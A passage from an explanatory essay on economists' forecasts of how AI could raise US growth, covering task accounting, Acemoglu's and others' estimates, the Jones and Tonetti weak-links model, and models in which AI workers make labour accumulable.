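A fall of 2 to 4 percent is easy to miss in wage surveys, and a modest amount of new investment would offset it. The Israeli and Miami results are therefore compatible with a large fall in wages if AI doubled the US workforce quickly. But they are evidence against the idea that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, since Israel's immigrants found work and unemployment came back down.

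Capital might also arrive more slowly for AI workers than it did in Israel. A small country can draw on the savings of the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so doubling its labour force would require a much larger share of those savings, and the world can't borrow from anyone else. Freeman's estimate that the global recovery would take three decades already allows for China saving 40 to 50 percent of its income.

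Migrants and AI workers differ most in their effect on output per person. If AI workers produced the extra 2 percent of GDP in CBO's estimate, output per person would rise by 2 percent instead of falling by 0.8 percent. Freeman writes in *Labor Market Imbalances* that a "massively larger labor supply" from immigration would reduce GDP per person and real wages. Only the fall in wages might also apply to AI workers.

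Migrants also need somewhere to live. Housing determined where the expellees went in Germany, Israeli families crowded into apartments, and CBO expects demand for homes to push up US interest rates slightly. AI workers would instead need chips, data centres and electricity, and robots for physical work, so doubling the workforce with them would require a great deal of investment before they did any work. For migrants, another country has already paid for their upbringing and education.

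The historical inflows also ended, and their size did not depend on how much profit Israeli or German firms made from employing Soviet Jews or German expellees. Companies can keep adding AI workers as long as each one earns more than it costs. They can also copy a skill from one AI system to all the others, whereas each Soviet engineer had to learn Hebrew separately. These cases therefore cannot show what happens when a workforce doubles repeatedly, which growth of 30 percent a year requires.

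If AI systems can do only some tasks, however, the extra labour would be concentrated in a few kinds of work, as it was in Miami. People doing that work could lose pay, while demand could rise for people doing other work. CBO expects immigration to have a mild version of this effect, with lower wages at first for people with no more than 12 years of schooling and higher demand for more-educated people to work alongside them.

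## Why do many economists expect about half a percentage point or less?

Companies mostly give AI particular tasks, such as drafting letters or answering customers. Most economists who forecast AI's effect on growth therefore ask how much of the economy those tasks make up and how much AI saves on them. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting". Its results can be converted into an equivalent number of AI workers, although the method itself doesn't count them.

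### Hulten's theorem

Task accounting relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, a small improvement in an economy with efficient markets raises TFP by roughly the share of the economy it affects multiplied by the percentage by which it cuts costs there.

Suppose the imaginary country, with its GDP of $5 million, spends 10 percent of that, or $500,000, on bookkeeping. If AI makes the same bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper, it frees $100,000 worth of labour and equipment. In an efficient market, the price of those resources reflects what they could produce elsewhere, so GDP rises by about $100,000, or 2 percent (10 percent multiplied by 20 percent).

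### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate and economist at MIT, used the theorem in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (released in April 2024 and published in a journal in 2025) to estimate how much AI would raise US productivity over ten years. He took his inputs from the few studies then available.

Acemoglu began with ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of how much of each task an AI system could do. From these, he estimated that tasks worth about 20 percent of GDP were exposed to AI. To estimate what share of them would be worth automating, he used a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, which found that US companies would save money by automating only 23 percent of the vision tasks AI could do. He assumed the same percentage held for all exposed tasks.

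He estimated the saving on each task by averaging the results of two experiments. Professionals who wrote with ChatGPT worked 40 percent faster, and customer-service staff with an AI assistant completed 14 percent more work. He treated the average, 27 percent, as the saving in labour costs. Tasks also need equipment, so he multiplied this by labour's share of their cost, 53.5 percent.

- 20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy affected
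- 27% × 53.5% = 14.4% average saving on those tasks
- 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% more TFP after ten years

The 2024 version of Acemoglu's estimate used a labour share of 57 percent and arrived at 0.71 percent over a decade, which adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) called 0.71 percentage points a plausible estimate, but pointed out that Acemoglu meant the total over ten years.

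GDP would rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity attracts investment. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with a capital share of one third, output eventually rises by about 1.5 times the gain in TFP, so a TFP gain of 0.66 percent would raise GDP by about 1 percent. Acemoglu's own estimate of the GDP gain is 1 to 1.5 percent, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

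Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66 percent is too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, but much other work depends on context and gives AI systems no clear outcome to learn from. He lowers his estimate to about 0.55 percent to allow for this, and was still giving that figure in June 2026.

The calculation is easy to check, but it uses early evidence to project ten years ahead. Both experiments date from 2023 or earlier and tested AI systems far less capable than current ones. Keeping the share of tasks worth automating at 23 percent for a decade also assumes that AI won't get cheaper.

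Acemoglu also seems to have misread the exposure ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories and scored a task 0.5 if AI could do 50 to 90 percent of it. According to *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), Acemoglu took that score to mean exactly 50 percent and left out the whole category. Arnon, of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, includes the category, gives more weight to the one above it, and finds that 40 percent of GDP is exposed. With that figure and Acemoglu's other inputs, the ten-year gain doubles to 1.3 percent.

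### Ten times as much from the same formula

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put larger inputs into Acemoglu's formula and got 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. They used Pizzinelli and colleagues' estimate that 60 percent of US tasks are exposed, which is based on the abilities each job requires. They also assumed computing costs would keep falling by 22 percent a year, which raises the share of exposed tasks worth automating from 23 percent to about 50 percent within the decade. For savings, they added an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster and used the customer-service gain after a few months, when it had grown to about 25 percent, which brought the average to 40 percent.

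*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from Acemoglu's own research centre, the MIT Stone Center, compares these inputs with the newer ones in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) wrote that working paper for the research institute of the AI company Anthropic.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
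| Exposed share of the economy | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 55% (0.80 in logarithms) |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 14.4% in 6 years |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times Acemoglu's. None of these differences looks extreme, but multiplied together they give a factor of about ten. Using the lowest and highest inputs they considered reasonable, Aghion and Bunel got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

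Aghion and Bunel's assumption about exposure makes the most difference and is also the least secure. Estimates based on tasks rather than abilities put exposure at just under 20 percent. The 60 percent figure is also a share of tasks, and they had to assume that the share of GDP is similar. Keeping Acemoglu's 23 percent would not be much safer, though, because it assumes that costs stop falling.

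As a check, Aghion and Bunel compared AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matched the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched digital technology in the United States from the mid-1990s. They expect the boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

Anthropic applied the same framework to records of how people use its model Claude and got 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026). People presumably choose Claude for the tasks where it helps them most, so the savings in those records may be larger than average.

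Hulten's theorem is an approximation, and Korinek and colleagues warn that it may be inaccurate for large gains. But when they solve their extreme scenario exactly, TFP rises by 13.4 percent, compared with 14.4 percent using the theorem, so the approximation affects the result much less than the inputs do. By 2030, GDP in that scenario is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15 percent a year, because automation also makes much new investment worthwhile. They do not estimate how likely this scenario is.

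### Estimates on one scale

Arnon's forecast for Penn Wharton adds a timetable to Acemoglu's formula. He assumes that companies will eventually automate 23 percent of exposed work, that savings in labour costs will grow from 25 to 40 percent, and that AI will spread somewhat like personal computers and the internet did. The boost to annual growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 in 2032, then fades to less than 0.04. GDP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075 than it would be without AI, but its long-run growth rate is almost unchanged.

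In *Miracle or Myth*, OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. They add up the savings in each industry and the benefits to other industries that buy its products, then subtract an amount because industries that gain little from AI become a larger share of the economy (Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*). A later version of their paper raises the range to 0.3 to 0.9 points.

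Much depends on how fast companies adopt AI. An OECD report summarised by Conversable Economist estimates that AI would raise labour productivity by up to 1.3 percentage points a year if it becomes more capable and spreads as fast as mobile phones did, but by only 0.2 to 0.4 points if it spreads slowly.

AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* puts the boost from AI in CBO's forecast at 0.1 points a year until 2036.

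The table converts these estimates into extra workers, using the Cobb-Douglas formula with fixed capital and a US labour force of 165 million. Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point is for GDP growth and corresponds to about a third of a point of TFP growth.

| Estimate | Extra TFP growth per year | TFP gain after ten years | Extra workers with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 0.7% | 1.6 million |
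| CBO | 0.1 points | 1% | 2.5 million |
| Arnon | 0.15 points | 1.5% | 3.7 million |
| Cowen | 0.33 points | 3.3% | 8 million |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 0.25–0.6 points | 2.5–6% | 6–15 million |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points | 6.8% | 17 million |

Even the largest of these gains is about a tenth of what doubling the labour force would produce. Some forecasts are higher, including one of 1.5 points a year from Goldman Sachs, but that is still far less than the gain from doubling the labour force within ten years.

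Cowen's estimate also differs from the others in how long the extra growth lasts. He expects an extra half point a year for 30 or 40 years, which would make GDP about 16 percent larger after 30 years. Arnon expects a gain of nearly 3 percent by 2055.

### Cowen's slow sectors

Cowen bases his argument on slow adoption rather than task accounting. He told Patel that government consumption makes up about 18 percent of the US economy, health care almost 20 percent and education 6 or 7 percent, and that adding non-profits brings the total to about half. Organisations in these sectors can use AI badly and still survive, and he thinks replacing them would take perhaps 30 years. Less regulated industries will adopt AI quickly, but he expects this to raise total growth only modestly.

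He called the percentages guesses, and the categories overlap. Public schools are part of government consumption, and many hospitals and universities are non-profits, so the slow sectors probably make up less than half of the economy. Arnon's figures still suggest that AI could do less of the work in some of these sectors. Arnon estimates that it could do 23 percent of the work of doctors, nurses and other health practitioners and 30 percent of teaching and library work, compared with 76 percent of office and administrative work.

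Slow sectors alone can't limit the extra growth to half a point. If half of the economy keeps growing at 2 percent a year, the other half only has to grow at 3 percent for the total to reach 2.5 percent. If the fast half grew at 40 percent, the whole economy would at first grow at 21 percent. Cowen's figure therefore requires the fast half to speed up only a little, or to shrink quickly as a share of spending.

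This shrinking is part of what economists call *cost disease*. When productivity rises in some industries, wages rise everywhere, so services that have not become more productive get more expensive and take up more of people's spending. Patel objected that this happens because workers are scarce, but AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that the problem is more general. If production needs five inputs and intelligence becomes plentiful, the other four limit output more, and additional intelligence is worth less.

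As an example, Cowen noted that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks a reliable supply of clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide one is not scarce. In rich countries he expects energy, regulation and public opposition to hold AI back. Such bottlenecks limit growth less when the economy can easily substitute other things for whatever is in short supply, but Cowen does not try to measure how easily it can.

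One of his examples does produce roughly his number. He suggested that a drug that now takes 20 years to develop might take 10. If every innovation arrived ten years sooner, but researchers started no more projects, the economy would end up ten years ahead of its old path. At 2 percent growth, it would be 22 percent larger than on that path, which adds half a percentage point a year to growth when spread over 40 years. If researchers also started more projects, growth would rise further.

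Cowen trusts the people who study how technologies spread, and says they never expect a rapid takeoff. The history of electricity partly supports him. Aghion and Bunel recount that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because early factories drove all their machines from one central shaft. Large gains came only after each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory floor.

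Generative AI has spread somewhat faster than earlier workplace technologies. Arnon reports that 26 percent of US workers used it at work in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, while major technologies typically reach 40 to 50 percent of workers in their first decade. But workers can use a tool long before their employers reorganise work around it. An AI worker that could take over an existing job might need less reorganisation than electric motors did, though.

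### If AI can do any job

Hulten's theorem gives a very different result for a doubled labour force. Twice as many workers produce as much as the existing workers would if each became twice as productive at every task. The exposed share of work and the share done with AI are then both 100 percent, and labour's share of costs is two thirds. A change this large has to be calculated with logarithms. The natural log of 2 is 0.69, two thirds of that is 0.46, and *e* to the power 0.46 is 1.59, so output rises by 59 percent, the same as in the Cobb-Douglas calculation with fixed capital. This figure omits the cost of running AI workers, which task accounting would subtract.

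The small forecasts therefore come from assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how widely companies will use it. They also leave out some ways AI could raise growth. Acemoglu's total excludes new products and tasks, improvements to work that machines already do, and major scientific advances, which he thinks are unlikely to matter within ten years. Arnon also leaves out new products and effects on innovation. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it ignores AI's help in producing ideas, but that weak competition among AI suppliers could reduce the gains.

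A single figure for savings can also miss how much a machine improves after it takes over a task. Jones and Tonetti argue that the main benefit of automation comes from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They estimate that machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people.

Defenders of the small estimates can reply that ten years is too short for many of these effects to become large. The model of Korinek and colleagues supports this reply for research, since faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. However, the model omits some feedback between research and automation. Economists at the International Monetary Fund, whose work Cunningham summarises, applied Acemoglu's method to Europe over only five years because the method does not capture longer-term transformation.

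Acemoglu accepts that more capable AI would change his estimates. He told Lichtenberg that very large productivity gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. In Partridge's interview *No need to run from the robots*, he said he would "probably have to rewrite" his estimates if a company built such a system, but he doubted that anyone would build one within five to ten years. *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he again rejected predictions of widespread automation in the next few years.

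## How much do the tasks that are not automated hold growth back?

Task accounting estimates what the economy gains when AI makes some tasks somewhat cheaper. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) consider a more extreme case, in which machines do some tasks infinitely well and people still have to do the rest. In their model, even this raises GDP surprisingly little.

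Jones calls the remaining tasks *weak links*. His example, according to Conversable Economist, is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. The shuttle would have exploded even if every other part had been perfect.

In the model, output combines many tasks:

*Y* = (Σ αᵢ*Y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here *Y*ᵢ is how much of task *i* gets done, αᵢ is a weight for its importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ below one, which makes every task essential. If one task is in short supply, doing more of the others helps only a little.

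Businesses do each task with either capital or labour, whichever is cheaper. They automate a task when a machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing, and the gain comes only as the machine improves.

### If machines did some tasks perfectly

Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Raising both sides of the formula to the power (σ − 1)/σ turns it into a sum with one term for each task. In a competitive market, each task's fraction of that sum equals its share of GDP. The automated tasks therefore account for *s* of the sum, and the others for 1 − *s*.

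Because σ is below one, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative. As the output of the automated tasks goes to infinity, their terms shrink to zero, which leaves 1 − *s* of the original sum. Reversing the exponent gives the change in GDP:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger GDP becomes.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
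|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| Half of GDP | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nine tenths of GDP | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for a third of GDP, or half of what labour earns. Making this work unlimited and free would raise GDP by 18 percent at σ = 0.3 by their rounding, or just under 19 percent by exact calculation.

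According to Conversable Economist, Jones's later essay, *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026), also gives a gain of 19 percent from replacing all cognitive labour, but with cognitive labour making up half of all inputs. The formula produces that result if σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

These gains are small compared with the effect of doubling the labour force. If the elasticity between capital and labour is also 0.3, doubling the number of workers who can do every task raises output by 39 percent before capital adjusts. An unlimited supply of AI workers who could do only cognitive work would raise GDP by 19 percent, about half as much. Adding about 57 million ordinary workers in the United States would have the same effect. Spread over 35 years, the 19 percent gain would add half a percentage point a year to growth, the same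 as Cowen's guess.

The formula leaves out one large gain, however, because it keeps everyone in their present job. If everyone who used to do cognitive work moved into a physical job and did it as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. Few of them would be that good straight away, so the gain would probably fall between the two.

### How easily tasks replace each other

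The results depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Perfect automation of cognitive work raises GDP by a fifth if σ is 0.3, but more than triples it if σ is 0.75. If σ is 1, perfect automation of even one task would make output infinite.

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for σ on estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, including the corrected average from Gechert and colleagues. Two other studies they cite put that elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7 and at 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ, because businesses can replace workers by automating whole tasks, which should make capital and labour easier to swap than one task for another.

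They also cite computers as evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US private business income spent on computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other things, businesses would have bought so much more of it as it got cheaper that this share would have risen. This supports a σ below one, though it doesn't show how far below, and the figures end before most of the recent spending on AI chips.

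Cowen's argument about slow sectors rests on this shift in spending, which economists call Baumol's cost disease after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, described it in terms of bottlenecks, saying that growth is limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve.

If half of all spending goes on tasks that machines do, and the cost of those tasks falls by 10 percent a year relative to everything else, this at first adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth. At σ = 0.3, people don't buy much more of what has become cheaper, so after 20 years the automated tasks account for only 19 percent of spending, and the same fall in costs adds about 2 points.

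An economy with a low σ has to keep automating new tasks to keep growing at the same rate, so the past pace of automation matters for any forecast.

### Asking a chatbot how much work is automated

Official statistics cover almost everything Jones and Tonetti needed except the share of tasks that machines do. To estimate that share, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature on each industry instead of hiring research assistants. They first asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in an industry that people could in principle do. Then they asked how far businesses had automated each task by dates roughly ten years apart, and averaged the answers.

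By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

Using this rate, Jones and Tonetti divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = growth from people and other sources + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

TFP in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 35 percent. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which accounts for all of the TFP growth. (An earlier version of the paper put the minimum at 5 points.) If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth.

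These results depend on the chatbot's answers. If the true rate of automation was half what they imply, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. People and other sources could then explain up to 1.1 points of the 1.2 percent, and the data would no longer show that machines had improved much faster than people. Changing σ makes less difference. The minimum gap is 2.2 points when σ is 0.1 and 6.2 points when σ is 0.5.

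In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times, which would show how much the answers vary but would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time. The average also depends on how finely the list divides the work. A list with ten kinds of clerical task and one kind of nursing would make the economy look more automated than a list with ten kinds of nursing.

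### Two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, so that new ideas improve machines and better machines help produce new ideas. They run this version twice.

The first simulation assumes that AI continues past patterns, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060 incomes are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The model also assumes population growth of 1 percent a year, so total GDP growth would take half a century, until 2075, to reach the sceptics' figure of about 3.5 percent a year.

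In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth in income per person starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless there are tasks that people must always do. No real economy can have infinite income. The model produces this result because nothing in it stops growth from speeding up.

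The paper's figures are still changing. Jones's May 2026 slides showed slightly faster growth for the first simulation, and 13 percent by 2040 for the second. The dates in the fast simulation are too early for the actual economy, because it starts in 2020 with growth at about twice the US trend, and US growth has not stayed that high since. Its "2040" is better read as 20 years after such an acceleration begins.

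Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly output, ideas and automation feed back into one another. Jones and Tonetti summarise this feedback in one number, Φ (phi), the percentage by which output per person eventually rises for each 1 percent rise in total output. If Φ is above one, each gain leads to a larger one and growth explodes. They get 2.06 for the computer case and 0.95 for past patterns.

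If Φ is below one, growth in output per person eventually settles at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. Past patterns imply a Φ of 0.95, so with population growth of 1 percent a year, the rate is 0.95 × 1% ÷ 0.05, or 19 percent a year. Even the simulation that looks like business as usual therefore eventually leads to extremely fast growth, although the economy takes a very long time to approach that rate.

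The 19 percent estimate is sensitive to small changes in its inputs because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. In Jones and Tonetti's approximation, halving the rate of automation with all else fixed lowers Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent a year. If the chatbot's estimates are off by a factor of two, growth could therefore fail to accelerate at all.

In his essay, Jones says it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, although US growth stayed near 2 percent a year through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers. One explanation he offers is that each technology eventually runs out of new ideas, and the next one arrived in time to keep growth from slowing. If so, AI might only keep growth at 2 percent for another 50 years. He also warns that weak links could bring the harms of AI sooner than the benefits,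 because someone who uses AI to break one link, such as the financial system, can do a lot of damage.

### The last few tasks

Past data can't show whether machines will eventually do everything, so Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last tasks.

| Assumption | Who earns the income in the end | Growth per person in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task by some date | Owners of capital earn all of it | Explosive |
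| The share of tasks people do shrinks forever but never reaches zero | Capital keeps a little over a third | 19% a year with past patterns, explosive with the computer rate |
| People always do 3% of tasks | Workers earn all of it | 0.5% a year |

If machines do everything, output depends only on capital, which people can build, and on how fast machines improve. If people always do a few tasks, those tasks end up taking all the spending. The economy can then grow only as fast as people get better at them, which is 0.5 percent a year in the model.

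In the simulation that assumes past patterns continue, the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so economists could watch growth for decades without learning which path the economy is on.

People could be much richer than now even if long-run growth slowed. If machines did 97 percent of tasks infinitely well and everyone worked on the other 3 percent, the model's formulas imply that output per person would be about 18 times as high as now. At 2 percent growth a year, reaching that level would take about 145 years.

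Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to do for at least several decades: helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Some of these are hard for machines, and others might stay human because people prefer it, as Jones suggests in his San Francisco talk. Chess, for example, is more popular than ever even though phones can beat the world's best player.

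### AI workers who can do anything

Critics of the model mostly accept its logic but doubt that human labour will remain the weak link for long. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that nothing in the January version was specific to AI. He suggests adding digital workers as a third way to do any task, alongside machines and people. Companies could add more digital workers by investing, so the slow growth of human labour would no longer limit the bottleneck tasks.

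The existing model can produce this result, because its capital does every task if the last ones are ever automated. Digital workers would change the timing. In the model, machines take over tasks gradually, starting with those they do best compared with people, whereas an AI worker that could do any job would take over many tasks at once.

Coey also expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where success would pay most, whereas in the model one general stock of ideas improves machines at every task. This objection seems weaker, since companies had the same incentive during the past 70 years and the historical rate of automation already reflects it. But research done by AI might shift toward the bottlenecks faster than human research did. He adds that data from the past 40 years or more barely reflect the latest progress in AI, which might make research more productive.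 He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks Jones's model should give growth forecasts close to his own if it uses his assumptions, and he attributes nearly all of their disagreement about growth to when such robots arrive. He reads the slow simulation as implying that they arrive in the 2040s or later.

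His main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. He assumes physical work will follow, because he thinks robot software can now learn about as well as people can and the remaining problems are mostly ordinary engineering. He also notes that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. If he is right about robots, the historical rate of automation is a poor guide to the next decade. But the measurements of AI progress he relies on mostly cover cognitive work, and at σ = 0.3 even perfect cognitive work adds only about a fifth to GDP.

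McCluskey accepts that people might keep some jobs, such as dementia care or sport, but doubts that growth requires them. Whether it does depends on how growth is measured. GDP includes whatever people pay for, so if they insist on human carers and athletes, a larger share of their spending will go to those services as everything else gets cheaper. This effect, known as cost disease, would slow measured growth even if factories and data centres were expanding very fast.

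Jones agrees that robots are decisive. In a June 2026 podcast interview (McDowell, 2026), he said growth would explode in standard models if AI and robots could do every task a person can. He doubted that this would happen within three to five years but saw no reason why it couldn't within 25. He said AI systems could help design better robots, though that might take a decade of trial and error. Even after decades of automation in car factories, he said, robots still can't thread the wiring through a car body. In his slides, he makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 robot race.

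Jones and McCluskey therefore disagree more about timing, a matter of one or two decades, than about economics. Jones told the San Francisco audience that he was persuaded AI could be different from earlier technologies, and he called another period of 2 percent growth "the worst case scenario".

Replacing human labour would not remove every weak link. Jones said in the podcast interview that people are always the weak link in the current model, but that land and natural resources could be too. McCluskey expects energy to limit growth after 2030. σ would still matter for these other limits, although he argues that it stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. If land and similar resources earn 5 percent of national income and machines do everything else infinitely well, the formula limits GDP to 3.6 times its starting level at σ = 0.3 and 20 times at σ = 0.5. An economy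 growing at 30 percent a year would reach the first limit in about five years and the second in about eleven, unless better technology made the same land and resources more productive.

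## How does a model reach growth of 30 percent a year?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines do every task, because the economy can then make its own workers. A haulage company that earns more today can buy more trucks, but it has to compete with other companies for a limited number of drivers. If AI could drive, the same money would buy both. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as making labour *accumulable*, meaning that people can increase it by reinvesting what they produce. Machines and energy supply are already accumulable, but labour, which matters as much to production, is not. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI to affect growth more than electricity or cars did.

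Davidson sees accumulable labour as a return to an older pattern. Until about 1880, higher output meant more food, which tended to produce a larger population. Then families in rich countries began having fewer children, and extra output stopped producing extra workers.

### The growth rate when machines do everything

Suppose AI and robots can do every job, and count them as part of a country's capital, *K*. Each year the country invests a share *s* of its output, *Y*, and a fraction δ (delta) of its capital wears out. Capital therefore changes by *sY* − δ*K*. Dividing by *K* gives its growth rate:

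*g* = *s*(*Y*/*K*) − δ

The same equation describes capital in an ordinary economy. If the imaginary country doubled its investment from 24 to 48 percent of output, capital would grow by 11 percent in the first year instead of 3. But the number of workers would grow more slowly than capital, so each new machine would add less output than the last, *Y*/*K* would fall, and growth would return to 3 percent.

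These diminishing returns disappear when capital includes the workers. Every extra dollar then buys some equipment and some AI labour to use it, so *Y*/*K* stays constant and output grows as fast as capital. Growth continues at the rate *g* as long as the country invests the same share of its output.

Full automation alone doesn't make *g* large. If a country invests 20 percent of its output, gets 40 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital and loses 5 percent of its capital a year, it grows at 3 percent a year. It could reach 30 percent by investing 35 percent of its output and getting a dollar of output from each dollar of capital. If it changed only one of the two, it would have to get $1.75 from each dollar of capital or invest 87.5 percent of its output.

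A *Y*/*K* of 1 means that the country's machines, including AI workers, produce as much in a year as they cost. If they produce only 40 cents a year for each dollar they cost, this takes two and a half years. According to the formula, then, whether growth reaches 30 percent depends on how quickly AI workers pay for themselves and how much of their output people would reinvest.

### How cheap an AI worker has to be

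Davidson considers AI robots that can do anything a human worker can, for less money. He tests them in a wide range of growth models, most of which produce explosive growth for plausible values of their other inputs. Many of these models also produce it under a weaker condition, that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above one, so that enough capital can replace any worker.

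An elasticity above one may still not be enough if the machines are expensive. If the elasticity in the imaginary country rose to 2 and nothing else changed, the output from each dollar of capital would fall towards 4 cents a year as capital piled up. At any ordinary saving rate, that is too little to replace the capital that wears out, so growth would stop.

Growth therefore depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. The table shows the effect of that price in the imaginary country's Cobb-Douglas economy, once AI workers do nearly all the work. Businesses would hold two thirds of their capital as AI workers and one third as other equipment, because that split produces the most output. The figures assume that 5 percent of all capital wears out each year and that technology doesn't improve.

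| Cost of building one AI worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if the country invests 20% | Growth if it invests 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0.37 | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| $50,000 | $0.58 | 6.6% | 15.4% |
| $25,000 | $0.92 | 13.5% | 27.4% |
| $10,000 | $1.70 | 29.1% | 54.6% |

Erdil and Besiroglu do a similar calculation for the United States. In their model, growth passes 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 multiplied by *s* to the power 10/7, where *s* is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 percent, which is normal for a Western country, the limit is about $15,000.

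Their estimate of an AI worker's actual cost is also about $15,000. They assume that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, that AI software could do the same work with the same amount of computation, and that chips cost what they did in 2023. Each of these assumptions is uncertain. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the model would give growth of only about 6 percent. But they also report that the price of computing halves roughly every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold difference in a little over eight years.

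Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 30 percent growth a year leaves out the cost of robots. An industrial robot for a job like spot welding costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, their model would give growth of about 7 percent a year. If half of them did, it would give about 11 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect robots to get much cheaper as factories make more of them, but they don't estimate how much cheaper.

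They also assume that capital wears out at a negligible rate, although the chips in their own cost estimate last only three years. They acknowledge that if capital wore out at 30 percent a year, the country would have to save 40 percent of its output. East Asian countries have saved that much, but it is twice the Western rate their calculation starts from.

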